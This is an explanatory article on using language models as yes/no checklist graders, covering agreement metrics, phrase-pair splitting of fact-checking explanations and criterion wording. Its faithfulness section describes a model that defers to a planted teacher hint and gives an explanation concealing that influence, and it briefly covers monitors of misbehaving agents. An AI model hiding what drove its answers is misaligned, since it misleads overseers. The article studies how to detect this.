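# Checking complex judgements with yes/no questions answered by a language model

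## How a language model checks a text, and how its answers are scored

In yes/no checking, a language model evaluates a text by answering many small questions about it. These replace one large judgement that a person would otherwise make, such as whether an explanation is good, whether medical advice is complete, or whether a research report covers its subject. An expert or a second model first lists what a good text has to do. The language model then answers yes or no for each requirement, and a simple rule turns the answers into a score or a pass/fail result.

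The *checker* is the language model that reads the text. Most researchers call it an LLM (large language model) judge. A *criterion* is one requirement with a yes or no answer, such as "Does the explanation give the year of the survey?", and a *checklist* is the full set of criteria for one text. Researchers also use "rubric", sometimes for a single criterion and sometimes for the whole list. A *verdict* is the checker's yes or no on one criterion. *Decomposition* is replacing one complex judgement with several simpler ones. The alternative is an *overall score*, a single rating for the whole text without separate criteria.

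### Why a single grade is hard to automate

People disagree when they grade the same text, so a model built to reproduce "the human rating" has no consistent rating to match. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), twelve participants read claims, evidence, and three rival explanations of why a fact-checking system was sure or unsure of its conclusion. They ranked the explanations for helpfulness, coverage, overall quality and two other properties. Kendall's W measures agreement between such rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), and 18 of the 20 values in the study were below 0.16. Twelve people is a small panel, but there are reasons to expect similar disagreement in a larger one. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that readers bring different abilities, cultures and preferences to an explanation,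 and that expertise also affects how they assess it.

Overall scores are also vague. Nobody can say exactly what separates a 6 from a 7, and an elegant explanation with a wrong number may get the same 6 as a clumsy one with the right number. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, measured how closely language models agreed when grading answers. When the models scored answers along a few abstract dimensions, their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with one another (1 would mean they ranked the answers in the same order). When they used a fixed checklist for each question, the correlation rose to 0.82.

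Expert judgement is also expensive. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 3,069 judgements of legal texts in about 242 hours, valued in the study at $48,500, or roughly five minutes and $16 per judgement. Human work is slow even with yes/no criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) needed about 500 person-hours to label 2,458 cases. A checker is far cheaper. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 2,304 reports for $629, or 27 cents each.

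### The four steps

Suppose a fact-checking system checks the claim "The new bridge halved traffic in the old town" and explains its conclusion: "A council count found 48% fewer cars on the high street in the month after the opening, which supports the claim."

Some texts must be split into pieces small enough to ask about. An explanation is split into *phrase pairs*, each made up of two phrases that the explanation links. In this example, "48% fewer cars" from the evidence is paired with "halved traffic" from the claim. Other texts, such as a chatbot's reply, are often kept whole.

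**Writing the questions.** For this phrase pair, one could ask whether both phrases concern the same part of town, and whether the figure is large enough to support the claim. Experts write some checklists, and language models write others. For *OpenBioRQ*, a strong model drafted five to eight criteria per question, which stayed the same for every answer. CheckEval, a 2025 method, uses yes/no checklists like these.

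The checker receives the text and a criterion and returns a verdict. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) represents this as a function that takes an instruction, a response and a criterion, and returns 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework that sends a separate request for each criterion, asks for a short reason with each verdict, and allows "cannot assess" as a third answer.

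A common way to combine the answers is to give each criterion a weight, then divide the weight of the criteria met by the total weight. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1, a text that fails only the criterion with weight 2 scores 4 out of 6, or 67%. Under a stricter rule, a text passes only if it meets every criterion.

### Where checkers are in use

Benchmark grading is the most visible use. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), researchers graded 3,474 AI Overviews on medical questions, which are the summaries Google generates above search results. They used 41,180 criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and sent each criterion to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a separate request.

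Checklist scores also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a small open model this way on 1,204 medical prompts. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses expert-written criteria both to grade finished models and to reward models in training.

Developers also use checkers to filter training data. The pipeline in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) keeps a synthetic question only if it passes three yes/no tests: the question does not give away its answer, the answer can be verified, and the answer is correct. Checkers also monitor AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests monitors that answer yes or no to whether an agent misbehaved. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026)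 recommends using language models to sort agent transcripts where keyword searches miss too much, for example refusals that contain none of the obvious words.

A wrong verdict in a benchmark shifts a model's rank a little. A wrong verdict used as a training reward teaches the model something false, and one used in monitoring may let a misbehaving agent carry on.

### Scoring the checker on 100 cases

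Testing a checker requires cases with known answers, called *reference labels*. These usually come from human annotators who have settled their disagreements. Suppose a test has 100 cases, each pairing one text with one criterion. According to the reference labels, the text meets the criterion in 80 cases and fails it in 20.

| | Checker answers yes | Checker answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
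| Criterion really met | 77 | 3 | 80 |
| Criterion really unmet | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the labels: 77 plus 5 out of 100, or 82%.

The *true positive rate* (TPR, or "sensitivity") is the share of met criteria that the checker marks as met, here 77 of 80, or 96%. The *true negative rate* (TNR, or "specificity") is the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Here that is 5 of 20, or 25%, so the checker misses three out of four failures. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of TPR and TNR, here about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

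*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. The formula is

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. The labels are "met" 80% of the time and the checker answers yes 92% of the time. Two raters answering at random at those rates would both answer yes in 0.80 × 0.92 = 73.6% of cases and both answer no in 0.20 × 0.08 = 1.6%, which makes p_e 0.752. Kappa is then 0.068 / 0.248, about 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

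Some researchers report *macro-F1*. The F1 score for "yes" combines the share of the checker's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases that it identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of that score and the F1 score for "no", which is 0.63 here.

The 82% is misleading because most of it comes from the mix of cases. A program that answered yes every time would score 80%. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, and its kappa would be 0. The mix in the example is realistic, since *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed data in which 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met". On a batch of poor texts, with 20 criteria met and 80 unmet, the same checker's accuracy would drop to 39%.

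The weakness does most harm when someone uses the checker to compare two systems. Say one system really meets 80% of its criteria and the other 40%. If the checker's TPR and TNR are the same for both, it will report 92% and 83.5%, and a gap of 40 points shrinks to 8.5. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show that the reported gap is always the true gap multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is called Youden's J and is 0.21 in this example. Balanced accuracy is Youden's J on a different scale, so they recommend it for choosing between checkers. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 labelled examples contained safety violations, and ranking by accuracy put a checker that caught 57% of the violations above one that caught 76%.

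Collot and colleagues object to kappa on two grounds. It was designed for consistency between two raters, while the test of a checker is whether it is right, and it moves with the mix of cases. The second objection is easy to confirm: keep the TPR and TNR of the example but let 99 of every 100 criteria be met, and kappa falls from 0.27 to about 0.09. Kappa still corrects the worst flattery of raw agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every model, and a headline figure of 85% went with a kappa of about 0.48. (Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out.)

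Balanced accuracy is imprecise when there are few cases of either kind. With only 20 unmet cases, a single verdict moves the TNR by five percentage points. Balanced accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which is wrong for a monitor whose misses do far more harm than its false alarms. It is safest to report TPR and TNR separately, with the number of cases behind each.

### Agreement with itself, with other checkers and with the truth

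Claims that a checker is "reliable" can rest on three quite different measurements.

A checker is consistent if it returns the same answer when someone runs it again. This proves little, since a program that always answers yes is perfectly consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from 2024, give each of 300 responses an overall score three times. All three scores were identical for 97.3% of the responses, but the scores' correlation with the average rating from nine humans was only 0.275. Disagreement among the humans doesn't explain this, since their ratings correlated at 0.967 with one another. Stronger models are less extreme, but Norman and colleagues found that two widely used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, were almost perfectly consistent while strongly favouring one answer in a pair because of its position.

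Agreement with other checkers is better evidence, though weaker than it looks. On the 931 criteria of a benchmark for research systems, two models in the *Autorubric* tests gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. Such figures suggest that the two models apply the criteria similarly, but they don't show whether the verdicts are correct. The same is true of the rise from 0.35 to 0.82 in *OpenBioRQ*, which also compared models only with each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared checkers with human labels on seven datasets with mostly graded criteria. On all seven, the checkers agreed with each other more than with the people.

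Shared mistakes are one likely reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had five small open models choose the better of two answers under two styles of prompt, and counted each combination of model and prompt as a checker. By their calculation, the ten checkers provided as much independent information as about 3.5 checkers whose errors were unrelated. Three frontier models from different companies were much more accurate, but together they provided only as much as 1.4 such checkers. Agreement was still a sign of accuracy in the tests by Pan and colleagues, where four checkers were right 96.6% of the time when they were unanimous, and a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time when they disagreed.

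Agreement with the truth is what matters, but it is the hardest to measure because the people who provide the reference labels also disagree. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 HealthBench cases, even though they only had to choose between "met" and "not met". Borgohain and Mariathas found that little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others, since the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts. Most of the disagreements were over borderline answers.

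How much people agree depends a great deal on what they are asked to judge. In *DRBench Pro*, annotators decided whether a report stated a piece of knowledge, choosing between "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied". Two annotators working independently agreed with a kappa of 0.841. In *PRBench* (2025), experts graded answers to professional questions and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589, while OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts at 0.603. A checker with a kappa of 0.6 therefore does about as well as a second expert on the *PRBench* criteria, but would fall well short of a human annotator on those of *DRBench Pro*.

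## Splitting an explanation into phrase pairs

An explanation of why evidence supports a claim mostly consists of links between phrases, each stating that a detail in the evidence amounts to part of the claim. Splitting the explanation into phrase pairs lets a checker judge each link separately. It also shows which parts of the claim the explanation doesn't link to any evidence.

### The drums example

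Take a short piece of evidence, a claim, and an explanation of why the claim supposedly follows:

- Evidence: "A man in a red shirt is playing the drums."
- Claim: "A person is making music indoors."
- Explanation: "A man is a person, and playing the drums is making music."

The explanation contains two phrase pairs, (man, person) and (playing the drums, making music). In each pair, the first phrase comes from the evidence and the second from the claim. The checker answers three questions about each pair.

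| Question | man, person | playing the drums, making music |
|---|---|---|
| Does the first phrase occur in the evidence? | yes | yes |
| Does the second phrase occur in the claim? | yes | yes |
| Does the first phrase imply the second? | yes | yes |

A seventh question is whether every part of the claim appears in a pair that passed. Here the answer is no, because "a person" and "making music" do but "indoors" doesn't. Everything in the explanation is true, but it doesn't show that the claim follows, since people also play the drums in parks.

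The order of the phrases in a pair matters. Reversing (man, person) to (person, man) would make it fail the third question, because not every person is a man. The pairs need to cover only what the claim mentions, so they can leave out the red shirt. A "no" on coverage doesn't mean the claim is false. If the evidence had placed the man in a recording studio, the claim would follow even though the explanation skipped a step.

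Some explanations deny a link instead of asserting one. A better explanation in this case would be "Playing the drums does not have to happen indoors." It contains the pair (playing the drums, indoors) but says that the first phrase does not imply the second. This correct explanation would fail the third question in the table. Whoever extracts the pairs therefore has to record which relation the explanation asserts, and the checker has to answer whether that relation holds.

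### How QA-NatVer pairs phrases

Researchers were judging claims phrase by phrase before today's language models. *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (2021) describes a system that pairs two phrases only if each is the other's closest match. *QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023), a fact-checking system, added yes/no questions. It uses *natural logic*, which reasons over ordinary phrases without translating them into formulas. For example, replacing "man" with the more general "person" keeps a simple positive sentence true.

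The system first cuts the claim into short consecutive chunks. For the drums claim, these might be "a person", "is making", "music" and "indoors". It also joins up to four neighbouring chunks into longer phrases, so four chunks give ten candidate phrases and eight ways of cutting up the claim. A word-alignment model then finds the words in the evidence that correspond to each candidate. The longer phrases are needed because "music" by itself would probably be paired with "the drums", and drums are not music. They let the system pair "is making music" with "is playing the drums", which is a sensible match.

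Next, a language model answers five yes/no questions about each pair, one for each way the two phrases might be related. For "a man" in the evidence and "a person" in the claim, the questions are roughly these. Is "a person" a paraphrase of "a man"? Given "a man", does "a person" hold? Does "a person" entail "a man"? Is one the negation of the other? Does one exclude the other? Only the second answer is yes, so the relation is "forward entailment". If several answers are yes, the system keeps the most probable relation. If none is, it treats the phrases as independent.

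A fixed automaton turns the relations into a verdict on the claim. It starts in the state "supported" and reads the relations from left to right, and each one keeps or changes the state. For the drums claim, two forward entailments leave the state at "supported". Nothing in the evidence bears on "indoors", so that phrase is independent and the automaton ends at "not enough information", which is the correct verdict.

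The system still has to choose among the possible ways to split the claim. It scores each split by how confident the language model was about the relations, and adds the probability that the model gives to the resulting verdict when it reads the claim and evidence whole. This overall judgement helps to select the split, and accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points when Aly and colleagues removed it from the score.

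With only 32 annotated training claims, QA-NatVer reached 64.0% accuracy on FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, and 70.3% with a stronger language model. ProoFVer, an older natural-logic system, reached 78.5% after training on more than 140,000 claims. QA-NatVer's accuracy fell by 7.7 points when it could use only the shortest chunks. Aly and colleagues also report a drop of 11.9 points when ChatGPT picked the relation in a single multiple-choice question, and they credit the yes/no format for the difference. But the ChatGPT version also used only the shortest chunks. It scored about 4 points below the yes/no version with the same restriction, and those two versions used different language models.

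In a human evaluation of the phrase pairs, annotators judged 87.8% of QA-NatVer's relations correct and only 63.4% of ProoFVer's, although ProoFVer reached the right verdict more often. ProoFVer assigned a wrong relation to about 16% of the pairs whose two phrases were identical. A system can evidently be right about most claims while more than a third of the relations it assigns are wrong, so the accuracy of its verdicts is a poor guide to the quality of its explanations.

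Natural logic cannot handle arithmetic or expressions of time, so it could not determine whether "48% fewer cars" supports "halved traffic". A checker that reads the pair as ordinary language might be able to.

QA-NatVer also works in the opposite direction from the drums example. It finds the phrase pairs first and builds its explanation from them, instead of starting with a finished explanation.

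### Getting pairs out of a finished explanation

No published method appears to both use a language model to parse a free-text explanation into phrase pairs and use a checker to answer yes/no questions about those pairs. The procedure in the drums example combines parts of several methods, and the evidence for it comes from tests of those parts.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2023) use the most similar extraction method in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*. (NLI, natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether a claim follows from some evidence, contradicts it, or neither.) They gave GPT-Neo, a small open language model, 20 worked examples for each type of answer and had it extract the two phrases that an explanation links. GPT-Neo then rewrote the claim by swapping one phrase for the other. In the drums example, "A person is making music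 indoors" would become "A person is playing the drums indoors". Finally, they gave the new claim to the model that had produced the explanation. If that model had accepted the old claim for the stated reason, it should accept the new one too.

Extraction worked much better with a language model than with hand-written text patterns. Sia and colleagues scored the rewritten claims from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with human versions. On human-written explanations, the patterns scored 0.64 to 0.69 when the explanation asserted or denied that two things were the same, but only about 0.01 when it said that one thing did not imply another. The language model, GPT-Neo, scored between 0.74 and 0.82 on all types.

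Swapping the phrases in a pair is riskier than asking about the pair. The method's logic treats the two phrases as interchangeable, but "playing the drums" and "making music" are not, since a pianist makes music too. The swap can also produce nonsense. Sia and colleagues mention the claim "the boy is outside", paired with an explanation that tire swings are usually installed outside, where a naive swap replaces the boy with a tire swing.

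For the questions, the nearest precedent is a questionnaire for people. Braun and Kunz (2024), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models*, had three raters read 100 explanations by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The raters marked which subphrases each explanation mentioned, choosing from the subject, verb, object, clothing and location of either sentence. They also answered three yes/no questions:

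- Does the explanation relate subphrases to each other? (84.2% yes)
- If the explanation is true, is the predicted answer correct? (96.8% yes)
- Is the explanation factually correct? (86.3% yes)

The raters agreed poorly on the first and third questions, but the 84.2% still suggests that most explanations of this kind contain pairs to extract. That figure comes from short descriptions of everyday scenes, where explanations tend to follow a template, so it would probably be lower for a legal argument.

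Braun and Kunz also state the coverage rule formally. In their model of how GPT-3.5 might reason, a claim follows only if every subphrase of the claim is entailed by at least one subphrase of the evidence. They extracted the subphrases with a grammar parser, but their results show that a language model is a better tool for this. They had to discard every sentence with more than one subject, verb or object, which left 30.8% of the data. The parser's fixed categories also split phrases in the wrong places. For example, the parser kept the verb "get" from a sentence about a man trying to get himself into shape on a treadmill, and the program then produced the explanation that "get" is the same as "exercising".

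### Logical forms, metaphors and atomic facts

Phrase pairs are one of several possible units, and logical forms are among the strictest. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024), a language model translates the explanation into formal logic, and a theorem prover tests whether the conclusion follows. If the proof fails, the model revises the explanation and the test is repeated. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) adds checks on the translation and allows up to ten rounds. A theorem prover would never skip "indoors", but it tests only the translation, which the language model can get wrong. It also needs every step written out, including steps a reader would find too obvious to mention.

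Metaphors need more than one pair. "Books are like imprisoned souls till someone takes them down from a shelf" compares books to souls and the shelf to a prison, though the word "prison" never appears. For *Automatic Extraction of Metaphoric Analogies from Literary Texts*, Boisson, Siddique and colleagues (2024) collected 204 such texts, about half of which leave at least one of the four terms unstated. They gave language models one term and asked for the other three. GPT-4 found 77% of the stated terms, and found all of them in 61% of texts. These figures are lower bounds, since the scoring marked "actors" as wrong where the text had "players". Human judges gave GPT-4's suggestions for unstated terms an average of 1.21 out of 2. Mixtral 8x22B, which was almost as good at finding stated terms, averaged only 0.75.

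The most widely used unit is the *atomic fact*. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines it as a minimal fact that describes a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. An atomic fact should be faithful to the original text, worth verifying, understandable on its own, and impossible to split further without losing meaning. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) uses a language model to split a text into atomic facts, checks each one against a source, and calculates the share that the source supports.

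The drums claim contains two atomic facts, that a person is making music and that this person is indoors. Checking them against the evidence shows that the second is unsupported, even without an explanation. Splitting the explanation into phrase pairs gives "a man is a person" and "playing the drums is making music", which are both true and don't reveal that the explanation never addresses whether the person is indoors. The list of parts for the coverage question therefore has to come from the claim. The phrase pairs add a record of which detail in the evidence the explanation uses for which part of the claim.

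### Errors in the split

A checker can judge only the pieces it receives, so mistakes in extraction carry over into every later step. How common they are depends mainly on how explicit the text is.

Language models can extract a single named item from an explanation almost perfectly. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) used the open model Qwen3-32B to find the intermediate step in explanations such as "Ingmar Bergman directed *Persona*, and Bergman was from Sweden". In a test on complete chains of reasoning, the model found the right name 99.5% of the time.

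Ordinary prose is harder to split, though the errors are mostly small. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 passages and the claims that a model had extracted from them, and found problems in 11 passages (9%). Five had slight shifts in meaning, three were not fully split, two produced claims containing a pronoun without its referent, and one produced an uninformative claim. The model did not invent or omit anything. Correcting the faulty splits changed the scores by an average of 0.07 for the affected passages and 0.006 across all 120.

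Even careful attempts to split the same sentence can produce different numbers of pieces. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT usually produced more. This matters when the final score is the share of pieces that pass, because splitting one correct statement into three gives it three times the weight.

Omissions are the more serious risk, and a prompt that produces cleaner claims may also lead to more omissions. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared three prompts for having Llama 3.1 70B extract claims from three sentences at a time. A language model graded the results, and its grades correlated with human grades at 0.60 for quality and 0.68 for omissions.

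| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the claims (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.67 | 4.69 |
| Missing claims per passage | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Wright and colleagues chose the third prompt because they were measuring the variety of claims across millions of texts and could tolerate missing some. The first prompt is better for checking an explanation, where a missing pair may be the one that is wrong. The first prompt misses a quarter as many claims as the third, though its quality is about a tenth of a point lower.

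An explanation can also leave a link unstated. Someone might write only "Drums are instruments" and assume readers know that playing an instrument makes music. If the extractor leaves out the pair (playing the drums, making music), the explanation fails the coverage question even though most readers would accept it. If the extractor supplies the pair, it repairs the explanation that the checker is supposed to judge. Gaps like this are common. Sia and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only about 60% of human explanations in a standard NLI collection were logically valid. The safest policy is probably to let the extractor supply missing pairs but label them, so that omissions and errors are recorded separately.

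The extractor must not correct mistakes either. *FactReasoner* (2025) prompts the model to copy false information unchanged and to add nothing that the text does not state. It also prompts the model to replace pronouns with names, because no one can check "he is on a stage" without knowing who "he" is. These instructions are in tension, since restoring context means adding words. *DnDScore* (2024) handles this by having a model first list what is ambiguous in a sentence and then rewrite the sentence to resolve only those points.

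Pieces that are too large cause a different error. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), one recurring mistake was accepting a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. If the extractor had paired "playing the drums" with "making music indoors", a checker might well have accepted the pair.

### When every piece is true and the whole is not

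Even if the phrases were extracted perfectly, some errors would remain, because splitting sentences into phrase pairs can lose track of who is doing what. Suppose the drums evidence is changed to "A man is watching a woman play the drums" and the claim to "A man is making music". The pairs are then (a man, a man) and (play the drums, making music). All the phrases occur in the texts, the first phrase in each pair implies the second, and the pairs cover the whole claim. But the claim doesn't follow from the evidence, because the woman is the one making music.

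Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark of such cases called MontageLie. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a language model list the events in each, shuffled them, and had the model write a fluent new summary in that order. In one original summary, a man's violence comes before the breakup and before the woman goes out with someone else. The false version keeps the same events but moves the outing to the front, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

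The test measured how often a method scored a correct summary above a false one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore, running on GPT-4o-mini, got 50.45%. The same model reached 64.23% when it rated the whole summary at once, so splitting the summary into facts removed what little ability the model had. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models would surely do better on whole summaries. A stronger model would not help FActScore, however, because FActScore checks only individual facts, and each of those is true even in the false summaries.

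One remedy is to add a check on the relations between the pieces. DoveScore, also by Zheng and colleagues, separates events from descriptions and scores the order of the events:

score = α × (share of events that are correct) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions that are correct)

Here α is the share of facts that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs that appear in the wrong order. Suppose a text contains three events and one description, all true, but puts the last event first. Two of the three event pairs are in the wrong order, so the order score is 1/3. The total is 0.75 × 1 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, while FActScore would give the same text a perfect 1.

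DoveScore, which splits a text and then checks the order of its parts, reached 65.25%, far above FActScore but only one point above the whole-text rating. On the texts with the fewest changes, it did slightly worse than the whole-text rating.

For phrase pairs, the equivalent remedy is to also ask whether the linked phrases are related in the same way in the evidence as in the claim. In the altered drums example, the answer is no, because the man in the evidence is not the one playing.

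### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Given these problems, splitting may not help at all. Hu, Long and Wang (2025) note in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that some fact-checking studies report gains from splitting and others report losses.

*MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into atomic facts, usually two to four, and accepted a claim only if the source supported every fact. This barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but made checking two to four times as expensive. The paper advises against splitting until it brings a clear benefit. Splitting did help in *QuanTemp* (2024), which covers claims containing numbers, especially when a claim was only partly right. The paper attributes this to the better evidence found by searching with a separate question about each part of a claim.

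*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both results. Splitting improved accuracy only when each part of the claim came with its own matching evidence. When the checker received the same block of evidence for every part, splitting did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the best size of piece also varies, with some checkers performing best on larger pieces than FActScore produces.

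Phrase pairs meet the first condition automatically, since half of each pair is the matching evidence. But a phrase may be too little evidence, as with the man who was only watching. Showing the checker both full texts along with each pair reduces that risk but makes requests longer.

Besides accuracy, another reason to split an explanation is to help its writer see what to fix. When "indoors" gets a "no", the writer knows which part of the drums explanation is wrong, without having to guess as they would from a single "no" to the whole explanation.

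### Why sound pairs don't make an explanation faithful

All the questions so far compare the explanation with the evidence and the claim. They can show that the explanation is a good argument, but not that it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually led the model to its answer.

A model might read the drums evidence and correctly answer that the claim doesn't follow. If someone then added "My teacher believes the claim follows" to the prompt, the model might change its answer to "follows" and explain that a man is a person and playing the drums is making music. Both pairs would still pass, and the coverage question would still fail, but only because this claim includes "indoors". Without that word, every question would pass, and the explanation could still leave out that the model was deferring to the teacher.

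The mention test checks for this kind of concealment. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a question about why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model answers "to be helpful". The tester then inserts one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the answer changes to "to take credit". Only that word was added, so it must have changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer stays the same after a word is inserted, a faithful explanation should leave the word out.

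| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | faithful | unfaithful |
| Answer stays the same | unfaithful | faithful |

Over many cases, the tester calculates the correlation between whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. A model that always or never mentions the insertion scores zero. Cheah and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with random words and with hints about what a teacher or other person believes. The correlations were near zero at first, and rose as high as 0.664 after reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for mentioning an insertion only when it had changed the answer. Part of that gain may be an artefact, because the reward relied on which insertions had changed the untrained model's answers.

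Asking a model what influenced it is no substitute. Cheah and colleagues also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but their explanations still didn't mention the influences they could now detect.

The test can miss paraphrases. Cheah and colleagues detect mentions by looking for forms of the inserted word, so "without telling anyone" would not count as a mention of "secretly". A checker answering "Does the explanation refer to this change?" could catch such paraphrases. A harder problem, which Bhan and colleagues point out, is that an insertion may change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on another part of the text. An explanation that cites that part would then be accurate but still fail the test. The test also covers only influences that someone thought to insert.

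Bhan and colleagues extract the intermediate step from an explanation, then test whether the model's internal activity represents it. When Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, answered two-step questions correctly, 77.8% of its explanations named the right intermediate step, but the named step was detectable inside the model in only 68.8% of cases. Detecting a step is only partial evidence that the model used it to reach the answer, since a model can represent a step without using it.

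Both approaches need access to the model that wrote the explanation, either to run it again on altered inputs or to read its internal activity. A checker with only the finished text can judge whether the argument holds, but it cannot tell whether the model relied on that argument.

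## Writing the yes/no questions, and how they compare with one overall score

The questions about phrase pairs stay the same for every explanation, but most other judgements have no ready-made questions. Someone has to decide what a good summary or medical answer must contain, then write questions that a checker can apply. The wording matters a great deal, and even well-written questions don't always give better scores than one overall grade.

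### What makes a criterion answerable

In the earlier example, the claim is that a new bridge halved traffic in the old town, and the explanation is that a council count found 48% fewer cars on the high street the following month.

"Does the explanation give a figure and describe the counting method?" is a poor criterion because it contains two conditions, and a "no" doesn't show which one failed. The checker needs a rule for any criterion like this. The grading prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) requires the checker to answer "true" only if the response meets every part. Lists of examples are an exception. If a criterion about iron tablets names some side effects after "such as", a response can meet it without mentioning any of them.

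A criterion also needs a fixed reference. The checker has to rely on its own knowledge to answer "Is the figure correct?", but it only has to read the response to answer "Does the explanation put the fall at 48%?" Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had a language model write both kinds of question. For a task to differentiate 2x² + 5x, one prompt produced a question about whether the response applied the power rule correctly. Another produced a question that included the solution: "Did the response simplify the derivative correctly to 4x + 5?" The second question is easier to answer, but if the question writer gets the derivative wrong, the checker will reject every correct response.

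The text must contain the evidence needed to answer each question. RuVerBench, a test set for checkers, had criteria removed if nobody could verify them. Nobody can tell from the bridge explanation, for example, whether its author looked at the original traffic data. One could instead ask whether the author claims to have looked at the data. That can be answered from the text, but a careless author could make the claim without having looked.

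Finally, "no" should have only one meaning. If the criterion is "Does the explanation describe the counting method correctly?", an explanation that never mentions the method might get a "no", although it contains no error. Furuhashi and colleagues gave their checkers a third option, "n/a". Another solution is to ask first whether the explanation describes the method and then whether the description matches the council's report.

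Criteria that describe faults cause a similar confusion. A concise response does not meet the criterion "The response is too long", so the correct verdict is "no" even though the response is good. The prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* gives the checker a long explanation of this. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by keeping only questions to which "yes" is the better answer. Reversing a question may also change the model's judgement. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) tests this with 1,000 answers to factual questions. Checkers judge whether an answer is truthful under one wording and whether it is not truthful under the other. If the wording did not affect a checker's judgement, its verdict would always switch between "yes" and "no" when the question was reversed.

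### Rewriting "The explanation is convincing"

"The explanation is convincing" has no fixed reference and bundles many conditions together. For the bridge claim, one could replace it with four questions:

1. Does the explanation cite a figure from the evidence? (Yes, 48%.)
2. Does it say who collected the figure? (Yes, the council.)
3. Is the figure a fall of at least 45%? (Yes.)
4. Does the figure cover the whole old town? (No, only the high street.)

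The explanation scores 3 out of 4. Two readers would probably give the same four answers even if only one of them found the explanation convincing.

But the four questions leave a lot out, including the cause of the fall in traffic. If the bridge opened at the start of the summer holidays, traffic might have dropped anyway, and a reader asked only whether the explanation was convincing could have thought of that. The questions also count equally, so failing to name the council would lower the score as much as measuring the wrong area. The 45% in question 3 is still a subjective judgement about what "halved" means, but the question writer makes it once for every text, instead of each reader making it separately.

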